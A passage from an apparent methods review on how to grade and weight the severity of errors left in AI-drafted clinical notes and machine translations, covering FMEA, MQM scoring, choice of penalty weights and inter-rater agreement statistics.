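Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, avoided this problem by searching medication orders at an Australian children's hospital for errors. They found evidence that staff had noticed only 9.3% of the prescribing errors on paper charts, and 15.4% in the first 70 days of an electronic system. A tenfold overdose is easier to notice than most prescribing errors, but if pharmacists caught only 15% of them, the expected harm in the example would be 4.25 points and the overdose would rank well above the wasted afternoon.

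Actual and potential harm can differ just as much. In the same trial, raters judged that 1,165 errors could have caused at least temporary harm that needed intervention. Panels that examined patients' records linked only 40 errors, in 21 patients, to actual harm. Staff had apparently noticed few of the errors, so luck probably explains more of this gap than vigilance.

Some safety programmes have a rule for when to grade by actual harm and when by possible harm. In the National Center for Patient Safety's *Safety Assessment Code (SAC) Matrix*, the US Department of Veterans Affairs tells staff to grade an actual event by the patient's condition and a close call by the most likely "worst case". Oddly, this means the overdose that the pharmacist caught could be graded catastrophic, while the same overdose given to a child who slept it off would be graded minor.

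The *Safety assessment code matrix* from the Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, repeats this rule, but the agency's worked example departs from it. In *How to Use a Safety Assessment Code Matrix*, a patient slides off a shower chair and hits his face, hip and shoulder, but X-rays find no fracture. The actual severity is minor, but the potential severity is catastrophic because similar falls have killed people. The guide tells evaluators to use the worse of the two. The matrix combines severity with probability to give a risk score from 1 to 3, and the fall scores 3 instead of the 1 it would have received for its actual severity. Probability has little influence on these scores, because the matrix gives every catastrophic event a 3, however unlikely.

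Most studies of AI notes grade potential harm, so the grade doesn't depend on whether a pharmacist catches the error, but it's unclear whether raters should consider the likely outcome or the worst one. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, an emergency physician scored GPT-4's errors from 0, for no potential for harm, to 7, for "Potential for death". Many dosing errors have some potential for death, so a rater who considers the worst possible outcome will use 7 much more often than one who considers the likely outcome.

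### Multiplying severity by detectability

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a way of ranking possible failures before they happen. Engineers in the aerospace and car industries used it widely, and hospitals adopted it in the early 1990s. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how a team maps a process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores every failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability of occurrence and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and deals first with the failures that have the highest numbers.

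Very different risks can have the same number. With some plausible scores for errors in clinical notes, a potentially fatal overdose ties with a spelling mistake:

| Error | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold overdose that a pharmacist nearly always catches | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
| Misspelt street name that nobody notices | 2 | 3 | 10 | 60 |

*Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) gives a similar example from car manufacturing. A safety hazard and a flaw in fit and finish each affect one vehicle in three. Both score 360, because engineers have a moderately high chance of catching the hazard at the design stage but can't catch the flaw. The 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different numbers, some of which stand for 24 combinations each.

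The underlying objection is that the scores, like those of CVSS, are only ranks, so their product, the risk priority number, has no clear meaning. Wheeler calls it "nonsense squared". In an example from Shebl and colleagues, a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for occurrence and 8 for detection ties at 192 with one scored 8, 3 and 8. If both become one point more severe, the milder failure rises to 256 and the graver one only to 216. Adding penalty points raises a related problem.

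Multiplying a loss by its probability is a valid way to calculate expected harm. FMEA also multiplies, but it uses ranks instead of these quantities. One reader of Wheeler's column proposed going back to monetary costs and estimated probabilities, but conceded that exact figures are much easier to obtain in theory than in practice.

Wheeler would write the three scores side by side as a code, with severity first. Sorting the codes puts the most severe failures at the top and uses occurrence and detection only to break ties. Another reader objected that a failure coded 811 would outrank one coded 799, although the second is nearly as severe, happens constantly and almost always escapes notice. Under Wheeler's code, a failure that is much harder to detect can't outrank one that is slightly more severe. The risk priority number, which is the product of the three scores, allows this, but the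 rate at which it exchanges severity for difficulty of detection is arbitrary. It remains in use, for instance in *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health*.

Severity scores in FMEA may also reflect potential rather than actual harm. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the teams' scores with incident reports. The reports described no harm or minor harm, while the teams mostly scored the same failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have presumed the worst, whereas staff who filed reports had seen what happened to the patient. The teams also failed to anticipate nine of the reported incidents, seven of which were omitted doses.

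### Severity as the chance of repair

A recent measure for scanned text goes further than FMEA and bases severity almost entirely on whether a reader can notice and repair the error. Programs that turn scanned pages into text usually get a character error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, replace the count of errors with a sum of severities. A language model compares the correct text with the program's output and grades each error on five levels:

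| Level | Charge | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cosmetic and fully recoverable | "3pm" becomes "3pM" |
| 1 | 0.25 | A non-word or obvious error that context repairs | "improving" becomes "imbroving" |
| 2 | 0.5 | A valid alternative that the reader may notice | "turn left" becomes "turn lift" |
| 3 | 0.75 | Detectably wrong, but the reader can't recover the original | "13th floor" becomes "23th floor" |
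| 4 | 1 | Reads perfectly, is false and gives no sign of it | "3pm" becomes "8pm" |

The charge can fall between levels because Nguyen and Zang average the levels' charges, weighting each by the probability that the model assigns to that level. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 each to levels 1 and 2, the charge is 0.375.

A program made six errors in a line of 35 characters, so the plain error rate is 6/35, or 0.171. A capital letter that became lower case and an added space have zero weight. One wrong word, which counts as three errors, contributes most of the total weight, and a missing space contributes the rest. The weights add up to 1.90, so the severity-weighted rate is 1.90/35, or 0.054.

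This scale measures concealment and largely leaves out consequences. The example at level 4 is the time of a team meeting, and the instructions to the model include the line "Magnitude doesn't matter; what matters is recoverability." A wrong meeting time can therefore get as much weight as a wrong dose. A tenfold overdose might get less weight than a slightly wrong dose, since a reader who knows the drug would see that something was wrong.

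The measure is useful for deciding which errors to check first. Nguyen and Zang asked readers of English, Vietnamese and Chinese to rate about 85 single errors in each language. By the readers' ratings, the tenth of the errors that the measure scored as most severe did 81% to 92% as much damage as the tenth that the readers considered worst. But the readers had learned the same five levels from worked examples, so their ratings show only that the model applies the scale much as people do. Nguyen and Zang leave open whether recoverability is the right thing to measure. For scoring a whole transcription, they still recommend a plain error rate that ignores case, spacing and punctuation.

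Their comparison of programs shows why hard-to-notice errors matter more with newer AI. EasyOCR, an older kind of program, reads "by" as "bv", which a spellchecker would flag. A vision-language model, which generates text from an image, writes "has" for "had", which a spellchecker would miss because both are real words.

### Separate scores for risk and difficulty

Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2025), in *SynCED-EnDe 2025*, keep consequence and concealment apart. Their dataset tests whether software can detect critical errors in translations from English to German. GPT-4o inserted errors into machine translations and later rated the 1,000 sentence pairs in the evaluation set on five scales from 1 to 5:

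- Severity (S) is the potential real-world harm if the error goes unnoticed.
- Adequacy deviation (A) is how far the meaning has drifted.
- Obviousness (O) runs from 1 for very obvious to 5 for extremely subtle.
- Localisation complexity (L) is how widely the error spreads through the sentence.
- Contextual dependency (C) is how much outside knowledge a reader needs to see it.

Two formulas combine the ratings:

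Risk = 0.6S + 0.4A

Intricacy = 0.35(6 − O) + 0.20L + 0.20C + 0.25A

Risk is meant to capture the consequences of missing an error, and intricacy is meant to capture how hard the error is to find. The largest term in the intricacy formula is backwards as printed, so a very obvious error (O = 1) adds 1.75 points and an extremely subtle one (O = 5) adds only 0.35. Replacing 6 − O with O would make the formula match its stated aim.

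The risk and intricacy scores also overlap because both include adequacy deviation, and Chopra and colleagues report that the two are strongly correlated. The obviousness rating alone was largely unrelated to severity. This suggests that neither can substitute for the other, although a language model supplied the ratings and the errors were artificial.

### Whether detectability belongs in the grade

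The best reason to count detectability is that one reader has already missed the residual errors. Suppose a draft has 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and a reviewer catches 80% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. Ten obvious errors and 40 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share has risen from half to four-fifths. The next reader will probably struggle to catch the same errors. For example, a puzzling dictation error such as "grown mass" will prompt the next doctor to check it, but a wrong dose that looks plausible will not.

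*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) supports the first step of this argument. Researchers planted errors in scientific papers and tested whether AI reviewers found them. For almost every system, detection rose on average as the errors went from subtle to blatant, and the strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest. The researchers call this scale "severity", so their most severe errors are the easiest to see, whereas Nguyen and Zang treat errors that give no sign at all as the most severe.

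Human review may be less selective. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and they caught omissions about as often as objective errors. When reviewers miss most errors of every kind, the mix of errors that remains is much like the mix in the original draft. However, the experiment did not compare subtle errors with obvious ones, so subtle errors may still have survived more often.

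The case against a combined grade is that it hides why an error is dangerous, and the remedy depends on the reason. If an error is dangerous because of its consequences, a hospital can set dose limits or require a second signature. If it is dangerous because nobody can see it, the hospital can show reviewers the recording or source text beside the draft. Detectability also depends on who reads the document next. The morphine error is easier to catch in a hospital where a pharmacist checks every order than in one where nobody does, but the dose, if given, would do the child the same harm in both.

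Studies of reliance on AI have a further reason not to include detectability in severity, because the miss rate already measures whether the reviewer noticed the errors. If a draft has two equally harmful errors, one obvious and one subtle, a reviewer who catches only the obvious one has a miss rate of 50%. Giving the subtle error four points for being hard to see and the obvious one a single point raises the miss rate to 80%, although the reviewer's behaviour and the potential harm are the same. It would be better to grade severity as if nobody will correct the error, record detectability separately, and multiply the two only where someone has measured how often the next reader catches such errors.

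## Turning severity levels into a score

Severity levels alone often don't settle which of two texts is worse. If one accepted draft still has twelve slight errors and another has three serious ones, comparing them requires deciding how many slight errors count as much as one serious error. Translators have developed the fullest system for weighting errors this way, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It began in 2014 in an EU-funded project, and the MQM Council, a group of volunteer specialists, now develops it. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) sets out its scoring rules.

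### The MQM formula

An evaluator compares a translation with its source, marks every error, and gives each one a type (such as accuracy, terminology or style) and a severity level. Each level has a multiplier.

| Level | Multiplier | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | A change the evaluator would merely prefer, or an error that isn't the translator's fault |
| Minor | 1 | Limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is |
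| Major | 5 | Serious effect on any of these, for instance because the meaning changes or the error is in a prominent place |
| Critical | 25 | Makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or risks serious physical, financial or reputational harm |

Among MQM's severity levels, only the definition of critical mentions harm, and it also covers errors that make a text useless without endangering anyone. The neutral level depends partly on whether the translator is to blame. If a source text gives the wrong dose and the translator copies it faithfully, the penalty can be zero, although the error is just as dangerous to the patient as one the translator introduced. Anyone who uses MQM to grade the errors that remain in AI output should drop this exemption.

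The penalty and the score are:

Penalty points = the sum, over all types and levels, of (number of errors × severity multiplier × type weight)

Score = 100 × (1 − penalty points ÷ number of words)

The type weight is 1 unless the project's managers change it. If a text of 1,000 words has 12 minor and 3 major errors, the penalty is 12 × 1 + 3 × 5 = 27 points, and the score is 97.3. Adding one critical error raises the penalty to 52 points and lowers the score to 94.8.

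Lommel and colleagues describe this score as the error-free portion of the text, which is accurate only if every error carries a one-point penalty and affects one word. A text with 41 critical errors in 1,000 words would score below zero.

Type weights let a customer deduct more points for the kinds of error that matter most to it. Lommel and colleagues suggest weighting accuracy above style for legal content, and style more heavily for marketing. If the three major errors in the example are accuracy errors, and accuracy has a weight of 2, the deduction for them rises from 15 points to 30 and the score falls to 95.8. Type weights can easily count the same consequence twice. An accuracy error in a contract is usually rated major because it could change what the parties owe each other, and the type weight then increases the penalty again for the same reason. For residual errors, it is simpler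 to leave every type weight at 1 and let the severity level reflect the consequence.

### Pass marks and the critical-error rule

A customer sets the pass mark by deciding how many penalty points per 1,000 words to tolerate. In one example from Lommel and colleagues, a buyer of legal translation tolerates 5 points, which makes the pass mark 99.5. A company that translates technical help written by users for other users tolerates 28, which makes it 97.2. The text with 27 points fails badly as a legal document but just passes as technical help. With the critical error, it has 52 points and fails both standards.

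Because most scores are close to 100, MQM also has a calibrated version that stretches the scale:

Calibrated score = 100 − points per 1,000 words × (100 − pass mark) ÷ tolerated points

If the pass mark is 90 for both customers, the 27-point text scores 90.4 as technical help and 46 as a legal document. Calibration makes it easier to see how narrowly a text passed or how badly it failed, but it doesn't change whether a text passes or the weight of one error relative to another.

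Many organisations add a rule that a single critical error fails the text, whatever its score. They need it because a multiplier of 25 is too small to guarantee a fail. A 1,000-word help text whose only error is critical scores 97.5 and would pass. The penalty weakens further as texts get longer, so a 5,000-word contract whose only error is critical has 5 points per 1,000 words, which exactly meets the legal tolerance. AHDI's per-line scoring of medical transcripts has the same weakness.

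Under a rule that fails any text with a critical error, the verdict can depend entirely on whether an evaluator calls one error major or critical, and a text with one critical error gets the same verdict as a text with six. Long texts also fail more often. If every 1,000 words has a 2% chance of containing a critical error, a text of 10,000 words has about an 18% chance of containing at least one. A study that compares the pass rates of AI-drafted and human-drafted documents therefore needs documents of similar length.

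Dividing by length can misjudge quality even when there are no critical errors. A large buyer of translations told Lommel and colleagues that its formula was too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. Its evaluators would fail a one-page sample for a single major mistranslation, but they would fail a seven-page sample after three or four, rather than the seven that dividing by length implies. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have noticed some errors become more alert to the next. When they surveyed quality specialists, tolerance for errors per page fell as texts got longer, and they offer a logarithmic version of the formula to match.

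That version may describe readers' impressions well, but it probably measures harm poorly. If seven pages contain wrong doses for seven patients, seeing the first six errors doesn't make the seventh more dangerous.

Very short texts are also a problem, because one major error in a 100-word email amounts to 50 points per 1,000 words, which fails even the technical-help tolerance. Lommel and colleagues advise against scoring a sample of less than about 250 words unless it is the entire text. When the European Parliament marks its contractors' work, it treats any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as if it had 1,500 (*Evaluation of translation assignments*, 2024).

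### Why ranks need a further assumption

MQM's severity levels are only ranks, like the NCC MERP categories and the scores in FMEA, so they don't determine the multiplier for a major error. Suppose one text has three major errors and another has twelve minor ones, which count for one point each. With a multiplier of 5, the first text is worse, with 15 points to the second's 12. With a multiplier of 3, the first has only 9 points and the second is worse. With a multiplier of 4, they tie. The definitions of "minor" and "major" give no reason to choose 5 over 3, and texts can be compared without a multiplier only when one is at least as bad as the other at every level.

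Adding the points also treats all errors at the same level as equally severe. A confusing instruction and a reversed one can both be major errors, and each counts for 5 points.

Finally, a plain sum assumes that each error does the same damage whatever other errors are in the text. Several scoring systems reject this assumption, though not in the same way:

- Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, a scale for legal translation at international institutions, charges for a repeated mistranslation or wrong term only once per text.
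- Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, limited their raters to the five most severe errors in each segment, usually a sentence or so, to stop long segments from dominating.
- The logarithmic version of MQM in effect charges more for each error as the text gets longer.

Penalizing a repeated error only once is fair to a translator who misunderstood one term. It suits residual errors less well, because readers are more likely to believe an AI-drafted note that names the wrong drug four times than one that names it once and the right drug three times.

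### Steep and shallow scales

Each MQM multiplier is five times the one before it. Lommel and colleagues recommend geometric steps like these to reflect the growing risk, but they don't derive the factor of five from any measurement of risk.

Other scales rise in roughly equal steps. If a hospital added up the 0-to-5 ratings from the UC Davis pilot, the false instruction to continue metformin would count as much as five irrelevant details about a patient's computer skills. If each level above 1 instead counted five times as much as the level below it, the metformin error would count as much as 625 of those details, and neither weighting is obviously right.

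Prieto Ramos also uses nearly equal steps. A wrong verb ending adds 1 point, a wrong year in one of several references to a date adds 2, and a definition that means the opposite of the original adds 3. A critical error, such as turning $870,941 of interest into $870.94 million, either adds 5 points or disqualifies the translation. At 5 points in 1,000 words, the translation would be "borderline" (4 to 6.99 points) and perhaps still usable, so only disqualification would make it unacceptable.

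The European Parliament's scale is much steeper at the top. A minor error has a multiplier of 50, a major one 150 and a critical one 1,500. To get the score, the Parliament multiplies the penalty by 100, divides it by the number of characters and subtracts the result from 100. With a type weight of 1, a critical error in a 1,500-character sample therefore removes all 100 points, while a major error removes 10.

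In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) scored the same annotations on both kinds of scale. Thirteen professional translators graded errors from 1 to 5 in English-to-Russian translations by seven machine systems and a human. One score was the sum of the grades. The other followed the usual MQM pattern, with 5 points for each error at level 4 or 5, 1 point for each at level 2 or 3, and nothing for level 1.

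| Translation | Sum of grades (lower is better) | MQM-style score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 11.25 | 8.21 |
| Human | 12.15 | 9.38 |
| Claude 3.5 | 12.56 | 9.27 |

The human translation comes second on the sum of grades but third on the MQM-style score, where Claude 3.5 overtakes it. This swap is weak evidence that the steepness of the weights matters, because the top three translations are statistically indistinguishable on the sum of grades and the MQM-style score also leaves out the mildest errors. Steepness has a clearer effect on how much severe errors contribute to the score. Across all eight translations, errors at levels 4 and 5 account for about 53% of the points in the sum of grades and 77% in the MQM-style score.

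The scales differ widely in how many of the mildest penalised errors equal one error at the top:

| Scale | Points, mildest level first | Mildest errors equal to one at the top |
|---|---|---|
| MQM default | 0, 1, 5, 25 | 25 |
| European Parliament | 0, 50, 150, 1,500 | 30 |
| Prieto Ramos | 1, 2, 3, 5 or disqualification | 5, or no number |
| Popov and colleagues, sum of grades | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |

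### Choosing the weights

The easiest way to choose weights is to use the customary ones. This lets an organisation compare its scores with those of others that use the same weights, but it doesn't show that the weights reflect how much harm the errors do. Customary weights also change over time. When Freitag and colleagues wrote in 2021, the MQM standard recommended a weight of 10 for major errors, but the default is now 5. With a weight of 10, the text with 12 minor and 3 major errors would score 42 points instead of 27 and would fail as technical help.

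Another approach is to choose the weights that give the most dependable rankings. Freitag and colleagues did this for translation systems from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). For each of two language pairs, professional translators marked errors in the output of ten "systems", some of them human translators. The researchers fixed the weight of a minor error at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one, and resampled the data for each weight to see how much the ranking changed. A weight of 5 best balanced keeping the ranking stable with telling systems apart. They dropped the critical level because its definition often depends on context and they expected raters to find the line between major and critical highly subjective. NOHARM, a benchmark of harm from AI medical advice, uses weights of 1, 8 and 24, which were also chosen to keep its rankings stable.

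A stable ranking doesn't show that the weights match the harm. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a glossary for the system, distinguishes reliability (getting consistent results) from validity (measuring what you intend to measure). Resampling tests only reliability. If raters consistently scored each translation by its length, the ranking would be very stable but wouldn't measure harm.

The results from Freitag and colleagues show that a ranking of systems is little help in choosing the right weight. They also ranked the systems by major errors alone. In each language pair the order was the same as with the full score, except that two neighbouring systems changed places. Weighting major errors ten times as heavily would therefore have had almost no effect on the ranking. But it would greatly change the score of any single text, and so affect whether it passes.

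Choosing weights for stability can work against measuring harm. Suppose a system makes one critical error in every 10,000 words. Most 1,000-word samples will contain no critical errors, but an occasional sample will contain one and gain 25 points. The higher the weight, the more the system's score depends on whether the sample happened to include the error. Weights chosen to keep rankings stable will therefore tend to be low for rare and dangerous errors, which are the most important ones to count when measuring harm.

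Weights can also come from the preferences of the people the errors affect. A researcher might ask patients how many wrong appointment times they would accept to avoid one wrong dose. Health economists value illnesses with similar methods, such as the standard gamble, in which people say what risk of death they would accept to be rid of a condition. Asking the people who bear the consequences is the most direct way to justify an exchange rate between errors. But patients can judge how bad an outcome would be much better than how often a given error leads to it.

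MQM's calibration is a commercial version of the same idea. Customers say how many minor errors, or major ones, they would accept in 1,000 words. If they answer ten minor errors or two major ones, a major error is worth five minor ones. One organisation that Lommel and colleagues describe derived its weights from past decisions. Its evaluators had rejected some translations with two or three errors and accepted others with twenty. Staff calculated the average number of errors at which evaluators began to reject a translation, tried several sets of weights, and kept the set that came closest to that threshold. They then tested it on new translations and asked the evaluators whether the scores matched their own impressions.

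*Preliminary Stage*, part of an online MQM tutorial, endorses this kind of test on the grounds that a good metric predicts what experts will say about a translation. The test makes sense for a company that wants consistent decisions, but it would be circular in a study of overreliance. If researchers fit the weights to what reviewers accept, the errors that reviewers habitually let through will get low weights, so the reviewers will look careful.

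The fourth source of weights is data on what happened to people. AHRQ's PSI 90 combines ten kinds of complication, including pressure ulcers and sepsis after surgery, into one measure of hospital safety. Each complication's weight depends on how common it is and on a harm weight. To calculate the harm weight, analysts estimate how much more often patients with the complication suffer outcomes such as death or readmission than similar patients without it. They multiply each excess probability by a rating of how bad the outcome is, and add the results. If a complication raised the risk of death by 5 percentage points and of readmission by 20, and the ratings were 1 for death and 0.1 for readmission, its harm weight would be 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07.

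This is the best justified method for measuring harm, because it uses data instead of guesses about how often harm follows. It still depends on preferences, since someone must judge how bad a readmission is compared with a death. PSI 90's weights can't be used for AI notes because they apply to complications, not to errors in a text. To produce similar weights for notes, researchers would have to follow a great many patients after errors entered their records, since the panels in the Australian medication trial could link so few errors to actual harm. As with any grade based on outcomes, the weights would also partly reflect how vigilant the staff were.

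The last option is to weight errors by how hard they are to fix. Freitag and colleagues gave minor punctuation errors a weight of only 0.1, partly because software can easily correct them. They wanted these errors to matter mainly as a tiebreaker between otherwise equal systems. A major punctuation error, such as a missing comma that changes the meaning of "Let's eat, grandma", still gets the full 5 points.

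The effort needed to fix an error is nearly irrelevant to weighting errors left in accepted outputs, because the person who accepted the output didn't fix them. It is a sensible basis for deciding whether an AI draft saves work, but it doesn't track harm. A tenfold overdose takes a single keystroke to fix, yet it is far more dangerous than a rambling but accurate summary that may take half an hour.

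### Alternatives to a single score

Whatever the weights, a total conceals how a text earned its points. Three texts of 1,000 words can get the same MQM score with nothing else in common:

| Text | Minor | Major | Critical | Penalty points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 97.5 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25 | 97.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 97.5 |

The simplest remedy is to publish the severity profile, meaning the number of errors at each level. This takes no extra work because evaluators already need these counts to calculate the score. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), another part of the MQM tutorial, begins with a table of errors by type and severity. In its example, ten minor errors add 10 penalty points, and two major errors, at 5 points each and doubled for their type, add 20. A reader who thinks 5 is too low for a major error, or that the doubling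 is unjustified, can recalculate the score from the table but not from the total of 30 alone.

A profile doesn't always show which text is better. Someone choosing between texts A and B must still decide whether 25 minor errors are worse than five major ones. They can do this without multipliers by comparing the counts at the worst level first and using the lower levels only to break ties, as Wheeler proposed for the scores in FMEA. By this method, text C is the worst of the three and text A the best.

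This procedure avoids choosing a number, but it assumes that no quantity of lesser errors can outweigh one graver error, which is a stronger assumption than any multiplier requires. That is reasonable when comparing an injury with spelling mistakes, but much less so when comparing one major error with 200 minor ones, which might make a text unreadable. A single doubtful grade at the top level can also greatly affect the result. For accepted AI outputs, a workable compromise is to report harmful errors separately and add up points only for the rest, so that good work elsewhere can't cancel out a dangerous mistake.

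Some evaluators split the score by the kind of error instead of its severity. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) uses separate MQM totals for adequacy (faithfulness to the source) and fluency. Popov and colleagues had their translators rate accuracy and fluency separately, each out of 100. The human translation came first for fluency (87.1) but third for accuracy (80.8), behind two machine systems, a difference that a single score would have hidden. Separate scores are useful for AI drafts generally, since fluent prose can make an inaccurate draft more persuasive.

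Evaluators can also set the overall score themselves. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), a simpler relative of MQM, they mark minor and major errors and then choose a number from 0 to 100. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) gives them descriptions of the score ranges. A translation that needs light proofreading scores from 65 to 80, and one that is unusable without complete retranslation scores 20 or less. The marked errors guide the evaluator but don't determine the score. The evaluator can therefore take account of how errors interact, which a formula can't do, but nobody else can see how the evaluator weighed minor errors against major ones. The descriptions also refer partly to the amount of revision needed, so the score again depends partly on the effort of repair.

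### How people use MQM now

Researchers and companies both use MQM in 2025 and 2026, but usually with different weights. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) calls MQM and ESA the de facto gold standards at WMT. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) follows the WMT version of MQM, with only major and minor errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026), a study from Apple, still describes 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor one and 0.1 for punctuation as the standard formula. In these scores, a mistranslated dose normally adds no more penalty points than any other major error. The 2021 scheme has a 25-point penalty, but only for segments too garbled for raters to pick out individual errors, and such segments are more likely to puzzle readers than to mislead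 them.

Almaghout and colleagues argue that as major errors become rarer, minor errors increasingly separate the best translation systems. If so, rankings of those systems depend more and more on minor errors, which have the least serious consequences and are the hardest for raters to agree on. But major errors have not become rare everywhere. Translators working for Popov and colleagues, who spent a median of more than six minutes on each segment of each translation, found 1.74 major errors per segment even among leading systems from 2024.

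Researchers use the method for more than ranking translation systems. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), professional translators and language models mark errors and their severity in translated questions used to test AI.

Commercial tools generally keep the critical level. Smartling, a translation company, says in its help page *What is MQM* that customers can't change the four severity levels but can change the weights and the number of tolerated points. Two companies can therefore both report an "MQM score" of 98 for texts of very different quality.

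In translate5, a program for managing translations, a language model can now mark the errors while ordinary software calculates the score. The default severity multipliers are 25, 5 and 1, and the project manager can change them. The model attaches a probability to each error. The program discards errors whose probability is below a threshold the manager sets and applies the full penalty to the rest, without reducing it for uncertainty. Reviewers can delete an error the model marked wrongly or add one it missed, and the program then recalculates the score.

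The program scores each segment separately and doesn't let any score fall below zero. Its documentation states that the average of these scores, weighted by length, equals the MQM score for the whole document. That can't be true when a short segment contains a grave error. A critical error should carry a 25-point penalty, but in a ten-word heading, which is about as long as many warnings on medicine labels, the floor of zero limits the penalty to 10 points. If the rest of a 1,000-word document is perfect, the average would be 99 instead of 97.5.

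## How far raters agree on severity

MQM weights minor, major and critical errors at 1, 5 and 25 points. If one rater calls an error major and another calls it critical, the difference is equal to 20 minor errors, so a severity-weighted score can depend heavily on who graded the errors. Trained raters usually agree moderately well on severity, but they often disagree about whether a passage contains an error at all. Their agreement is hardest to measure on rare, dangerous errors.

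### Statistics for agreement

Suppose two raters, A and B, grade the same 100 errors. Each calls 50 of them cosmetic, 40 functional and 10 harmful, but they sometimes put the same error in different categories.

| | B: cosmetic | B: functional | B: harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cosmetic | 40 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| A: functional | 9 | 28 | 3 | 40 |
| A: harmful | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 50 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

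The raters gave the same grade to 40 + 28 + 6 = 74 errors, so their percentage agreement is 74%. Some of this is luck. If both had handed out grades at random in the same proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 42% of the errors. Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.42) = 0.55

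A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. Researchers commonly call 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, though these labels are only a convention.

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, even though calling a harmful error cosmetic is worse than calling it functional. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when two grades are close. With linear weights on three levels, grades one level apart get half credit and grades two levels apart get none. The raters were one level apart on 24 errors, so their observed agreement becomes 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.86. Random grading would put 48% of errors one level apart, so chance agreement becomes 0.42 + 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.66. Weighted kappa is then (0.86 − 0.66) ÷ (1 − 0.66) = 0.59. Quadratic weights, which give three-quarters credit for grades one level apart, raise it to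 0.64. Readers therefore need to know which kind of kappa each study used before comparing the values.

Krippendorff's alpha approaches the problem from the other side:

Alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

It works for any number of raters, allows missing grades, and can treat the levels as unordered categories, ranks or numbers. Its value for this table is also 0.55 when the levels are treated as unordered categories. It suits a project in which five reviewers each grade only some of the errors.

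The intraclass correlation measures agreement on numerical scores, such as ratings from 0 to 10. It estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the errors rather than from differences between raters or from chance. If one rater always scores two points higher than the others, some versions ignore the gap because that rater still puts the errors in the same order. Other versions count the gap as disagreement, and these are better when the scores will become penalty points.

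### When harmful errors are rare

Two raters can have a high kappa and still disagree completely about which errors are most severe. Suppose each rates the same 100 errors and calls 60 cosmetic, 38 functional and 2 harmful. They agree on all the cosmetic errors, but each rater calls the other's two harmful errors functional. They still agree on 96 of the 100 errors, and their kappa is 0.92.

Comparing only "harmful" with "not harmful" exposes the problem, but the result then depends on a couple of errors:

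| Harmful errors on which both raters agree | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | −0.02 |
| One | 98% | 0.49 |
| Two | 100% | 1.00 |

The physicians who graded AI notes from simulated intensive-care rounds reached a kappa of 0.91 on severity, but almost all of those errors were in the lower bands, so the result is weak evidence of how they would grade a dangerous error. The 85.7% agreement on clinical significance in the 2018 study of dictated notes is also hard to interpret. About 6% of the errors in the unedited drafts were significant, and two people who each labelled 6% of errors as significant at random would agree 89% of the time. The notes that both physicians judged may have had a larger share of significant errors, which would make 85.7% more impressive.

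A study can avoid this problem by adding dangerous errors to the sample it uses to test agreement. At a minimum, it should print the full table of grades so readers can see how often the raters agreed on the top level.

### Finding an error and grading it

Two raters can agree on how severe an error is only if both consider it an error. The intensive-care physicians agreed much less on whether a detail was wrong than on how severe an error was.

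Translators show a similar gap. Popov and colleagues had three annotators independently mark errors in each segment, using ESA. Between pairs of annotators, the marked errors overlapped by 59%. Even this figure overstates their agreement, because the formula measures how much of one annotator's marked errors the other also marked, and counts the overlap as complete when the first annotator marked none.

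Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, tested agreement more directly by asking professional translators to review existing error marks. They used news documents that machine systems and a human had translated from English to German or from Chinese to English. Three translators first marked the errors in each document. One then reviewed their own marks, and the other two reviewed each other's. The interface did not show who had made the marks.

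| What the reviewer did | Own earlier marks | Another translator's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the mark unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed it | 6–8% | 12–13% |
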